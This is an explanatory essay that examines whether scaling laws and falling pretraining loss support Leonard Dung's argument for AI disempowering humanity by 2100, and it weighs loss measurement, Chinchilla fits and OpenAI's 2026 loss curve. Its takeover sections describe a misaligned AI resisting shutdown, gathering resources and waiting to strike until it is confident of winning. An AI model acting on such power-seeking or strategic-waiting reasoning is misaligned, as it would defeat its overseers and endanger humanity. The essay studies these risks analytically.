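# From falling prediction loss to the capability to disempower humanity

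## Loss, capability and the argument that connects them

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts how it continues, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual continuation more probable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that these predictions improve very regularly as model size, training text and computing power increase. The formulas that describe this pattern are called scaling laws. Developers can use them to estimate how well a large model will predict text before they build it.

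A separate literature is about whether AI could one day take control of the future away from humans. The concern is systems that plan, act over long periods and outperform people at things like weapons research or political persuasion, not text prediction itself. Some arguments that AI could become this powerful rely on the scaling laws, because they are among the most orderly facts about AI progress. How well the scaling laws support these arguments depends on what they measure.

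### What loss measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In both training and testing, the model's score depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

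The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the arithmetic with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With made-up probabilities, and with each word counting as one token, it goes like this:

| The model sees | Actual next token | Probability it gave that token | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
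| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The number in the last column is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The average of the three numbers is about 2.76. A model's pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the same average taken over a large body of text that the model has never seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 16, which means that the average loss is the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over 16 tokens each time. Lower values of both measures are better. For example, if a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and left the other two probabilities unchanged, its loss would be 2.53 and its perplexity about 12.6.

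Loss can't fall all the way to zero on ordinary text, because the speaker might have liked cheese.

Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) starts from the surprisal of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability to base 2. This is the smallest number of bits needed to encode the token for a reader who has the same model. The three tokens in the table take about 12 bits together, an average of 4 each. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, emphasizes this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, and he proposes loss as a shared measure that AI companies could use in setting safety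 standards.

A loss figure means little unless we know the text it was measured on and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two and another leaves it whole, the two losses are averages over different numbers of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of the constants in their formulas depend on such choices and have no fundamental meaning. OpenAI's recent figures avoid part of this problem because every model was tested on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and that the text was a set of code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training.

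Prediction loss also covers only one stage of training, called pretraining. In this stage, a developer starts with a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes) are random, has it predict a very large body of text token by token, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual text more probable. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights afterward. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work with McCandlish and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, says post-training teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, among other things. In *Measuring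 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on any of this, though it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

Raschka argues that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model that connects it to tools, lets it apply the knowledge. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by using the same method with a million times as much pretraining. Developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the loss figures but objects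 that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

### Dung's argument

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, wrote at the end of that pretraining era, and his evidence comes from it. His complaint was that warnings about AI mostly appeared in blog posts, forums and think-tank reports, so that critics had no canonical argument to attack. He offered them one with five premises:

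1. By 2100, humanity is able to build an AI that is able to disempower humanity permanently.
2. If humanity is able to build such an AI by then, someone will.
3. If someone builds such an AI, someone will build a misaligned one, which is to say one that doesn't try to do what its designers want.
4. If there is a misaligned AI with this ability, there will be one that also tries to disempower humanity.
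5. If a misaligned AI has the ability and tries, humanity will lose its power permanently by 2100.

Together, these five premises imply that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument is valid, since each "if" is satisfied by the premise before it, so whether it succeeds depends on whether the premises are true. Dung invites readers to estimate the probability that they are. The probability a reader gives to all five being true together is the minimum they should give to the conclusion, because AI could also disempower humanity in other ways, above all if people deliberately turned a powerful AI against it.

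Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. Extinction is one such condition, and he thinks it is the most likely one. He explains the other kind by comparison with chimpanzees, which still exist but whose living conditions depend on human goals that they have no say in. To count as disempowering humanity, an AI must actually exert its power over people, not just be able to.

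An AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity, in the strong sense used here, when it would succeed if it tried. Magnus Carlsen is capable in this sense of beating Dung at chess, because he would win if he wanted to, even though he might lose on purpose. Dung sets aside a weaker sense, in which an AI needs only a non-negligible chance of success, because he wants to argue that disempowerment will happen, not just that it might. Similarly, saying that humanity is able to build such an AI means that the AI will exist if companies, states and others put enough effort into building it and too little into stopping it.

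The strong sense of "capable" makes the fifth premise close to a tautology, as Dung acknowledges. If a capable AI is one that would succeed if it tried, then once it tries, the only open question is whether it succeeds before the deadline. Any doubt about whether people could fight back becomes a doubt about the first premise.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides things differently. His six-premise argument, one of Dung's models, first has AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, and then needs a further premise for that power-seeking to scale up to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. An AI that tries and fails fits comfortably into Carlsmith's scheme. In Dung's, it was never capable. (Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.)

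Dung also draws on Carlsmith for the kind of AI he has in mind. He defines powerful AI as AI whose cognitive abilities make it superior to humans in some domains that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking and social persuasion. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. Superintelligence is vastly superior in all or virtually all of them, by a margin like the one between humans and dogs. Every superintelligence is therefore an AGI, and every AGI is a powerful AI. The first premise requires only that some systems on this scale be both dangerous and buildable.

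### From scaling to general intelligence

Dung first argues that many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity. Humans control the planet because of their cognitive abilities, so a being that surpassed them in enough important domains would normally be able to take that control. He adds that AI has advantages besides intelligence: signals travel much faster in computers than in neurons, AI doesn't tire, and its copies can coordinate almost instantly. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one, so whoever has the hardware to train a powerful AI can probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it. Such systems might improve AI further, and people might simply hand them control of important infrastructure.

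Next he has to show that systems of this kind can be built by 2100. He defends a stronger claim than he needs, that AGI can be built by then, and this is where he brings in the scaling laws.

A model's scale depends on its parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights), its training data and its computing power. Citing Kaplan and colleagues, Dung reports that performance improves smoothly as scale increases. He says these scaling laws cover only the task the model trains on directly, predicting the next token, and writes: "Improvements in other related capacities cannot be predicted."

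Dung then notes that, in the five years before he wrote, bigger models had done far better on virtually every interesting benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and had acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked. One is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new kind of task from a handful of examples in its input, with no further training. He knows of no important capacity that anyone has shown not to improve with scale. He concludes that the best-supported hypothesis is arguably that more scaling will bring AGI. He also argues that the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 looks a lot larger to him than the step from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning, and that it would be quite a coincidence if progress stopped during the smaller step.

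He bases the deadline on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's projection that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow roughly ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. Some critics think that language models lack an ingredient of intelligence, such as a causal model of the world or the ability to learn from little data. He asks them to name the missing capacity precisely and explain why scale is unlikely to supply it, since present models typically have some version of whatever the critics bring up.

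He calls all this tentative. He claims only that AGI needs no fundamental conceptual breakthrough, not that today's exact algorithms will be enough. He adds that if AGI does need a breakthrough, the time left until 2100 is longer than the field's whole history up to when he wrote.

The argument goes beyond the scaling laws when "performance" stops meaning loss and starts meaning capability, a shift that is easy to miss because the word stays the same. In the 2020 paper, performance means loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured how well those models predicted other pages from the same collection. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text, and found that results there improved roughly in step, though they stayed worse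 by a constant amount. This is evidence that skill carries over from one kind of text to another, but the skill is still only that of predicting text. A scaling law relates loss to resources, and neither measures the ability to design a vaccine or break into a bank, let alone to do these things better than people can. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on it.

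Dung measures performance on benchmarks by scores on tasks, and he predicts these by a different kind of reasoning. He expects scores to keep rising with scale because they have done so in the past, but he has no formula for calculating a model's score from its loss. The scaling laws make it credible that more scale will keep improving something. Dung infers by induction from past benchmarks that this includes the abilities that matter, up to the level that matters. His final claim, that an AI with superior abilities would win a struggle with humanity, rests on the comparison with other mammals and the list of AI's advantages.

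### The five assumptions

Inferring the first premise from falling loss requires five assumptions. Dung doesn't list them in this form, but he says something relevant to each.

- *Trend*: loss will keep falling as resources and methods improve. This is false if the curve flattens for good because developers run out of useful text, chips, money or ideas.
- *Task*: lower loss brings better performance on the tasks that matter. This is false if further gains in prediction come from guessing names, dates and formatting more accurately, while skill at research or hacking stays where it was.
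- *Reach*: the improvement extends to the kinds and levels of ability that disempowerment needs, within the period that the argument names. This is false if models go on improving and yet level off below humans in the domains that confer power, or overtake them only in the next century.
- *Agency*: the resulting systems can use their abilities in sustained pursuit of goals. This is false if they answer any single question superbly but cannot hold a plan together for months while circumstances change around them.
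- *Sufficiency*: superior ability in the relevant domains is enough to overcome human resistance. This is false if an AI that beats people at research and persuasion still loses to them, say because they control the factories and power stations and have other AI systems on their side.

Scaling laws and loss curves like OpenAI's provide direct evidence only about the trend assumption. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss curve has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecaster can use such a curve to check whether the trend is holding, but must compare loss with test scores to check the task assumption.

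The task assumption can hold even if the reach assumption is false, but the two look similar, and people who argue from benchmarks tend to conflate them. A model could keep getting slightly better at biology with every drop in loss and never become as good as a working biologist. Dung's remark about the distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4 is an argument about reach, since it concerns how much further models have to go.

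Dung's definition of powerful AI includes only one of the three properties in Carlsmith's first premise, advanced capability, which is the source of Dung's list of domains. It leaves out agentic planning, meaning that the system makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over humans would lead to. Agency therefore has to be addressed separately. Dung does this in a note, where he argues that present systems differ from full agents only in degree, that enough agency might emerge as long-term planning and reasoning improve, and that developers have reasons to build agents deliberately in any case.

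The sufficiency assumption requires that an AI turn its abilities into power and that this power come at humanity's expense. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats these as separate claims. He thinks that most of the discussion has focused on the first and that the second doesn't follow automatically. He also distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives, with food, shelter and friends; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Dung's definition is closest to permanent and total disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting AI to become that strong is speculative.

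Listing the assumptions separately also matters for the arithmetic. Someone who gives each of the five a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 59% for the whole chain. As with Dung's premises, this is a minimum for the probability of the first premise, which could be true even if the trend or the task assumption failed. For example, reinforcement learning might make models far more capable while pretraining loss stays the same, or a new method might replace language models altogether.

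### Being able to and trying to

All five assumptions concern what an AI could do, while Dung's fourth premise concerns whether it would try. His argument for that premise doesn't use scaling laws. It rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips will make more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources, and disempowering humanity would help with both. Dung argues that a misaligned AI will therefore try to disempower humanity once it believes that it can succeed, that success would be useful and that the attempt would have few drawbacks.

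The agency assumption belongs in the first premise, even though it can look like part of this fourth one. The phrase "would succeed if it tried" is hard to apply to something that cannot try. A chess program that only rates positions, and never picks a move, has no record of wins or losses however good its ratings are. The first premise requires a system that could pursue a large goal over a long time. It leaves open which goals the system has, and an AI with every ability on Dung's list might use them all to do what its designers want.

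An AI's capability affects whether it would try to disempower humanity, because one of Dung's conditions for an attempt is that the AI believes it can succeed. He expects an AI that could succeed to be smart enough to know it. He also considers the objection that a weaker AI might try too early, cause massive damage, fail, and so frighten humanity into stopping. He grants that this could happen, but replies that an AI able to do so much damage might also be able to work out that it should wait until it was confident of winning.

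## How well pretraining loss can be predicted

Of the five assumptions, the trend assumption has the most orderly evidence. Researchers can estimate a model's loss before training it, and OpenAI has done this for a model that used a thousand times more computing power than the models on which it based the estimate. But such estimates apply to a fixed training method, while the trend assumption is about the coming years, when developers will keep changing their methods, data and spending.

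### The formulas

In the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, loss follows a power law in each of three resources:

L = (K/X)^a

L is the loss, X is the amount of the resource, and K and a are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. The exponent a is about 0.076 when X is the number of parameters, 0.095 when X is the number of training tokens, and 0.050 when X is compute, if the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting amount. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

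With enough of everything, a formula like this lets loss fall to zero, which can't happen on ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues said that their trends would have to flatten out at some point, and ventured a very rough guess of 1.7 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.)

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula:

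L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with infinite training text, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants empirically from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

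They then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The top row of this table puts those numbers into the formula, and the other rows multiply both of them by ten and by a hundred:

| Parameters and tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with E = 1.69 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
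| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| A hundred times both | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each row needs a hundred times as much compute as the row above it. Each hundredfold increase about halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06. The loss never stops falling, but each hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by only about half as much as the one before.

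More data and a bigger model can't fully replace each other. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, because only the model-size term in the loss formula would disappear.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found problems with the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered the data points from one of the original paper's figures and refitted the formula. The published constants matched the points poorly, and the published error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. The new fit puts E at about 1.82. It barely changes Chinchilla's loss, from 1.94 to 1.97, but it shrinks the part that further scaling could remove from about 0.25 to about 0.16. So two fits to the same experiments can differ by a third on how much improvement is left, even when they give similar losses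 for models that people have already trained.

Forecasting the loss of a new training run is harder than fitting a curve to finished runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models trained the same way with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction, and few fields can extrapolate accurately over three orders of magnitude. But OpenAI published the forecast only after it had come true, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made public in advance.

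### From compute to calendar time

Training the models in the same way matters a lot because the constants in these formulas depend on the mix of training text, the architecture (the design of the network), and the training recipe. They also depend on the test text.

A detail of the training recipe can change the conclusions. According to the 2020 laws, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the weights smaller as training goes on. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths. A poor split between model size and text wastes compute. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company as Chinchilla,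 had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. It took nearly as much compute as Chinchilla, but the 2022 formula predicts a higher loss for it, 1.99, and Chinchilla did outperform it.

The formulas predict the loss that a given amount of compute will achieve, but not when anyone will use that much. Forecasting the loss of the best model in 2030 therefore also requires forecasting how much developers will spend, how cheap chips will be, and how much methods will improve.

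The simplest such forecast is that compute grows by a constant factor each year. Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla and uses ten times more compute every year, increasing model size and data by equal factors. By the 2022 formula, loss falls by 0.072 in the first year, 0.051 in the second and 0.036 in the third, so the curve flattens over time. For loss to fall at a constant rate, compute has to grow by a larger factor each year, or the methods have to keep improving.

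### OpenAI's loss curve

The curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 doesn't flatten. Pachocki's figures start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and later models go below 0.8. A loss can be turned back into a probability by raising e to the power of minus the loss. GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of about 37% on average, GPT-4 about 40%, and the best later models more than 45%. (These are geometric means, the kind that one gets by multiplying probabilities together and taking a root. Ordinary averages would be higher.)

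These numbers don't show that loss has halved since Chinchilla's 1.94, because the test text, the tokenizers and the floor (E) are all different. If E for OpenAI's code were 0.7, a model at 0.8 would have little left to gain, but if E were 0.3, most of the improvement would still be ahead. Hoffmann's 1.69 doesn't help decide between these values, because it is the floor for different text.

METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham get their factor of seven from the slopes, since loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the average chance that a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2% of its value each year, and now rises by about 17%. The fit leaves out one point, an unreleased OpenAI model. The ratio depends on the choice of fit, and the Swedish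 news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's range is four to ten times.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. The arithmetic above shows why. For the curve to fall seven times faster at a given distance from the floor, the logarithm of compute must grow seven times faster. A developer whose compute had been tripling every year would now have to increase it about 2,000-fold every year, or improve its methods by an equivalent amount. No developer's data centers grow that fast. Something other than a smooth increase in resources must explain the bend, and there are several candidates.

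One of them is that the earlier line was unusually flat. Loss fell by 0.08 within about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it then hardly changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. METR's slow line therefore averages one big drop and a long plateau, so its rate of 0.022 a year doesn't describe any period very well.

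In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the plateau and its end. gw says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. A model internally named Spud followed around March 2026, just where METR's lines meet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then used its computing power, which had also been growing. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for a further increase in scale, or several overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should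 have included it.

If gw is right, the steep part of the curve shows a company catching up to where it would have been anyway, and the curve should flatten again once the company has caught up. If AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research, the steep part could last or get steeper. Thirteen models from one company can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same bend.

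Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on December 4, and Techkoll reports that METR finds they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account of the plateau. But Anthropic may also have accelerated slightly, which OpenAI catching up would not explain. The two companies used different test text, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

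Both curves show loss against time. Raschka would love to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute, and we could answer most of these questions with that chart. If the 2026 models used far more compute than the earlier ones and their loss falls on the old scaling curve, the scaling laws have not changed. If their loss is well below that curve, OpenAI has found better methods.

### Whether the shape is real

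Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord is concerned the bend in the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The tokenizer, the kind of text, or the size of the test set could have caused this.

OpenAI's tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and about 200,000 for GPT-4o. With a larger vocabulary, the same text usually becomes fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91 nats per token, or 910 nats in total. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 910/950, or 0.96. The new model would look worse by 0.05, which is more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate.

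It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, pretraining improved more during the plateau after GPT-4 than the measured loss shows, and the real bend is less sharp. That still wouldn't explain the fall after February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again around then, because a switch in 2024 would have raised the loss of all the later models together.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Ord objects that newer models are trained with more focus on code than older ones were. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at predicting anything else. Raschka, who takes the curve as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, lists "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix" among the unglamorous work that may bring further gains. A change like that could lower the loss on a code test a good deal.

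This is why some researchers won't use loss for such comparisons. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on text collections from different years to find out which were best. They thought that models trained on different data obviously couldn't be compared by their loss on a fixed dataset, which is how OpenAI's chart compares them. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted that these would be noisier.

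Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how much this matters in practice. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their base models' loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection of text. He adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer, and used only text from after the models' training data ends. The three losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov concludes that testing on code doesn't matter much.

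That is good evidence that loss on code doesn't measure skill at code alone, but it only partly answers Ord. When models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, the larger ones will predict everything better, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Ord's worry is about a single company changing its mix of training text from one model to the next. Such a change could move the loss on code by a few hundredths, and the entire change from GPT-3.5 to the newest models is only about two tenths. Ivanov also found that losses on individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly as those on the mixes, and OpenAI's codebase is a single dataset.

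OpenAI admits that its held-out test set is small. This is probably the least serious of the three problems. Every model was tested on the same text, so any unusually hard files were hard for all of them, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. But a small sample can't represent much other text. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. The direction of the curve seems reliable, because it would take a very odd set of errors to turn flat or rising loss into the lowest losses OpenAI has ever recorded, and Anthropic's loss fell too. The factor of seven is far less certain, because the tokenizer, the training mix and two years of trouble with scaling could each account for some of it.

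### Better methods

If loss can fall much faster than compute grows, better methods must account for much of the fall. Researchers usually express this as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to get the same result as before. "Algorithmic" is a loose word, because it normally includes better data.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how AI companies probably calculate how much computation new methods save. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and new methods. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods have cut the computation needed by a factor of about three. This is one of the main practical uses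 of a scaling law. The law assumes fixed methods, so any departure from it shows how much the methods have changed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated these savings for loss itself in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using published results on standard test texts from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The margin of error was wide, from five to fourteen months per halving.

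A later estimate is higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, placed around 200 models on it, and estimated how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the project, reports that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. The estimate is based on benchmark scores rather than loss, and part of the sixfold gain may come from better post-training, which doesn't show up in pretraining loss.

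Patel and Han got a much smaller number. They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on each combination, using up to 10^19 operations. Over the whole period, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better models to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44, or less than a factor of two a year.

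Scale may explain part of the gap between two and six. Many improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson's example, again with invented numbers, is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the network for each token. It might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a run that is 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han, discussing their own result, think that better models mainly made large amounts of compute usable at all, rather than saving compute. When developers increase the scale, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Experiments with 10^19 operations would miss nearly all of this. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

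This complicates the idea that better methods could replace more compute. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of three at the 2026 scale, but might reduce it by only a factor of 2.5 at the 2025 scale. He considers the difference small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and don't increase their compute much in between. Over ten years it could be large. An estimate of a sixfold yearly gain comes from a period when compute was constantly growing, so it may not apply once that growth stops.

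Compute seems to have mattered less at the frontier in recent years than outsiders assumed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the training run in the second row of the table above would take about 6 × 10^25. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out new methods even if the final training run doesn't use much.

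This partly supports the trend assumption, because loss can go on falling even if training runs stop getting much bigger. But the forecast then depends on a steady supply of good ideas, which no scaling law predicts. OpenAI's loss barely moved for three years and dropped sharply within a few months, which is about what one would expect if progress depends on when particular problems get solved.

Data may run out first. The data term in Hoffmann's formula shrinks only when developers find more text to train on, and in Patel and Han's experiments, better data was the larger source of progress. They point out that nobody is generating another internet, and that filtering the existing one can only help so much. If text written by AI models can't make up for this, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They see no particular reason to expect that, but they didn't test it. They also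 mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much past progress on data came from trial and error, with developers training models on different text, comparing them, and keeping what worked. Automated researchers could do much of this.

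## From lower loss to higher task scores

Even if loss keeps falling, the argument also depends on the task assumption, which is that lower loss brings better performance on the tasks that matter. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, because they give researchers scores to compare with the loss. Models with lower loss usually score higher, but a particular score is much harder to forecast than the loss, and larger models have done worse on some tasks.

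### What an average can hide

In a 10,000-token solution to a math problem, a single token, such as the name of the theorem to use, can determine whether the answer is right. A model that gives this token a probability of 1% will almost always fail, and one that gives it 90% will usually succeed. The two models' losses on that token differ by about 4.5 nats, but averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the difference is only about 0.00045. At METR's slower rate for OpenAI's models, 0.022 a year, loss falls by that much in about a week. Raising the probability of every token from 45% to 45.02% would lower loss by the same amount, but no user would notice the change.

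A model could gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why loss predicts scores poorly, the other being that no simple family of curves fits every task. In practice, though, abilities usually improve together. Whatever helps a model pick the right theorem probably also helps it predict other mathematical text, which would noticeably lower its average loss. Whether average loss changes with ability reliably enough for forecasting is an empirical question.

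### Predicting a score in two steps

Forecasters can reduce the averaging problem by measuring loss on the benchmark itself. In one question from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, the dog gets wet and runs away again. The forecaster shows small models the scene followed by this ending and measures their task loss, which is their prediction loss on the correct ending alone.

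Task loss roughly follows a formula like the one for ordinary loss, with a floor and terms for model size and data, so the forecaster can extrapolate it to a bigger model. They then plot the small models' accuracy against their task loss, fit an S-curve, and read off the accuracy at the bigger model's predicted loss. The curve is S-shaped because weak models score near chance and strong ones can't exceed 100%.

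Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this formula for the S-curve:

accuracy = c − d/(1 + e^(−k(L − M)))

L is the task loss, c is the highest possible accuracy, and c − d is roughly the accuracy of guessing. M is the loss at the middle of the S, and k sets how steep it is. Putting their constants for two benchmarks into the formula gives these accuracies. (MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and the loss is in bits per byte of the answer.)

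| Task loss | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 91% |

When the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7, accuracy rises by 8 points on MMLU and 22 on HellaSwag. In the steep middle of the HellaSwag curve, an error of 0.02 in the loss forecast becomes an error of more than four points in the score. The top of the curve is also partly an assumption, because Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit sensible.

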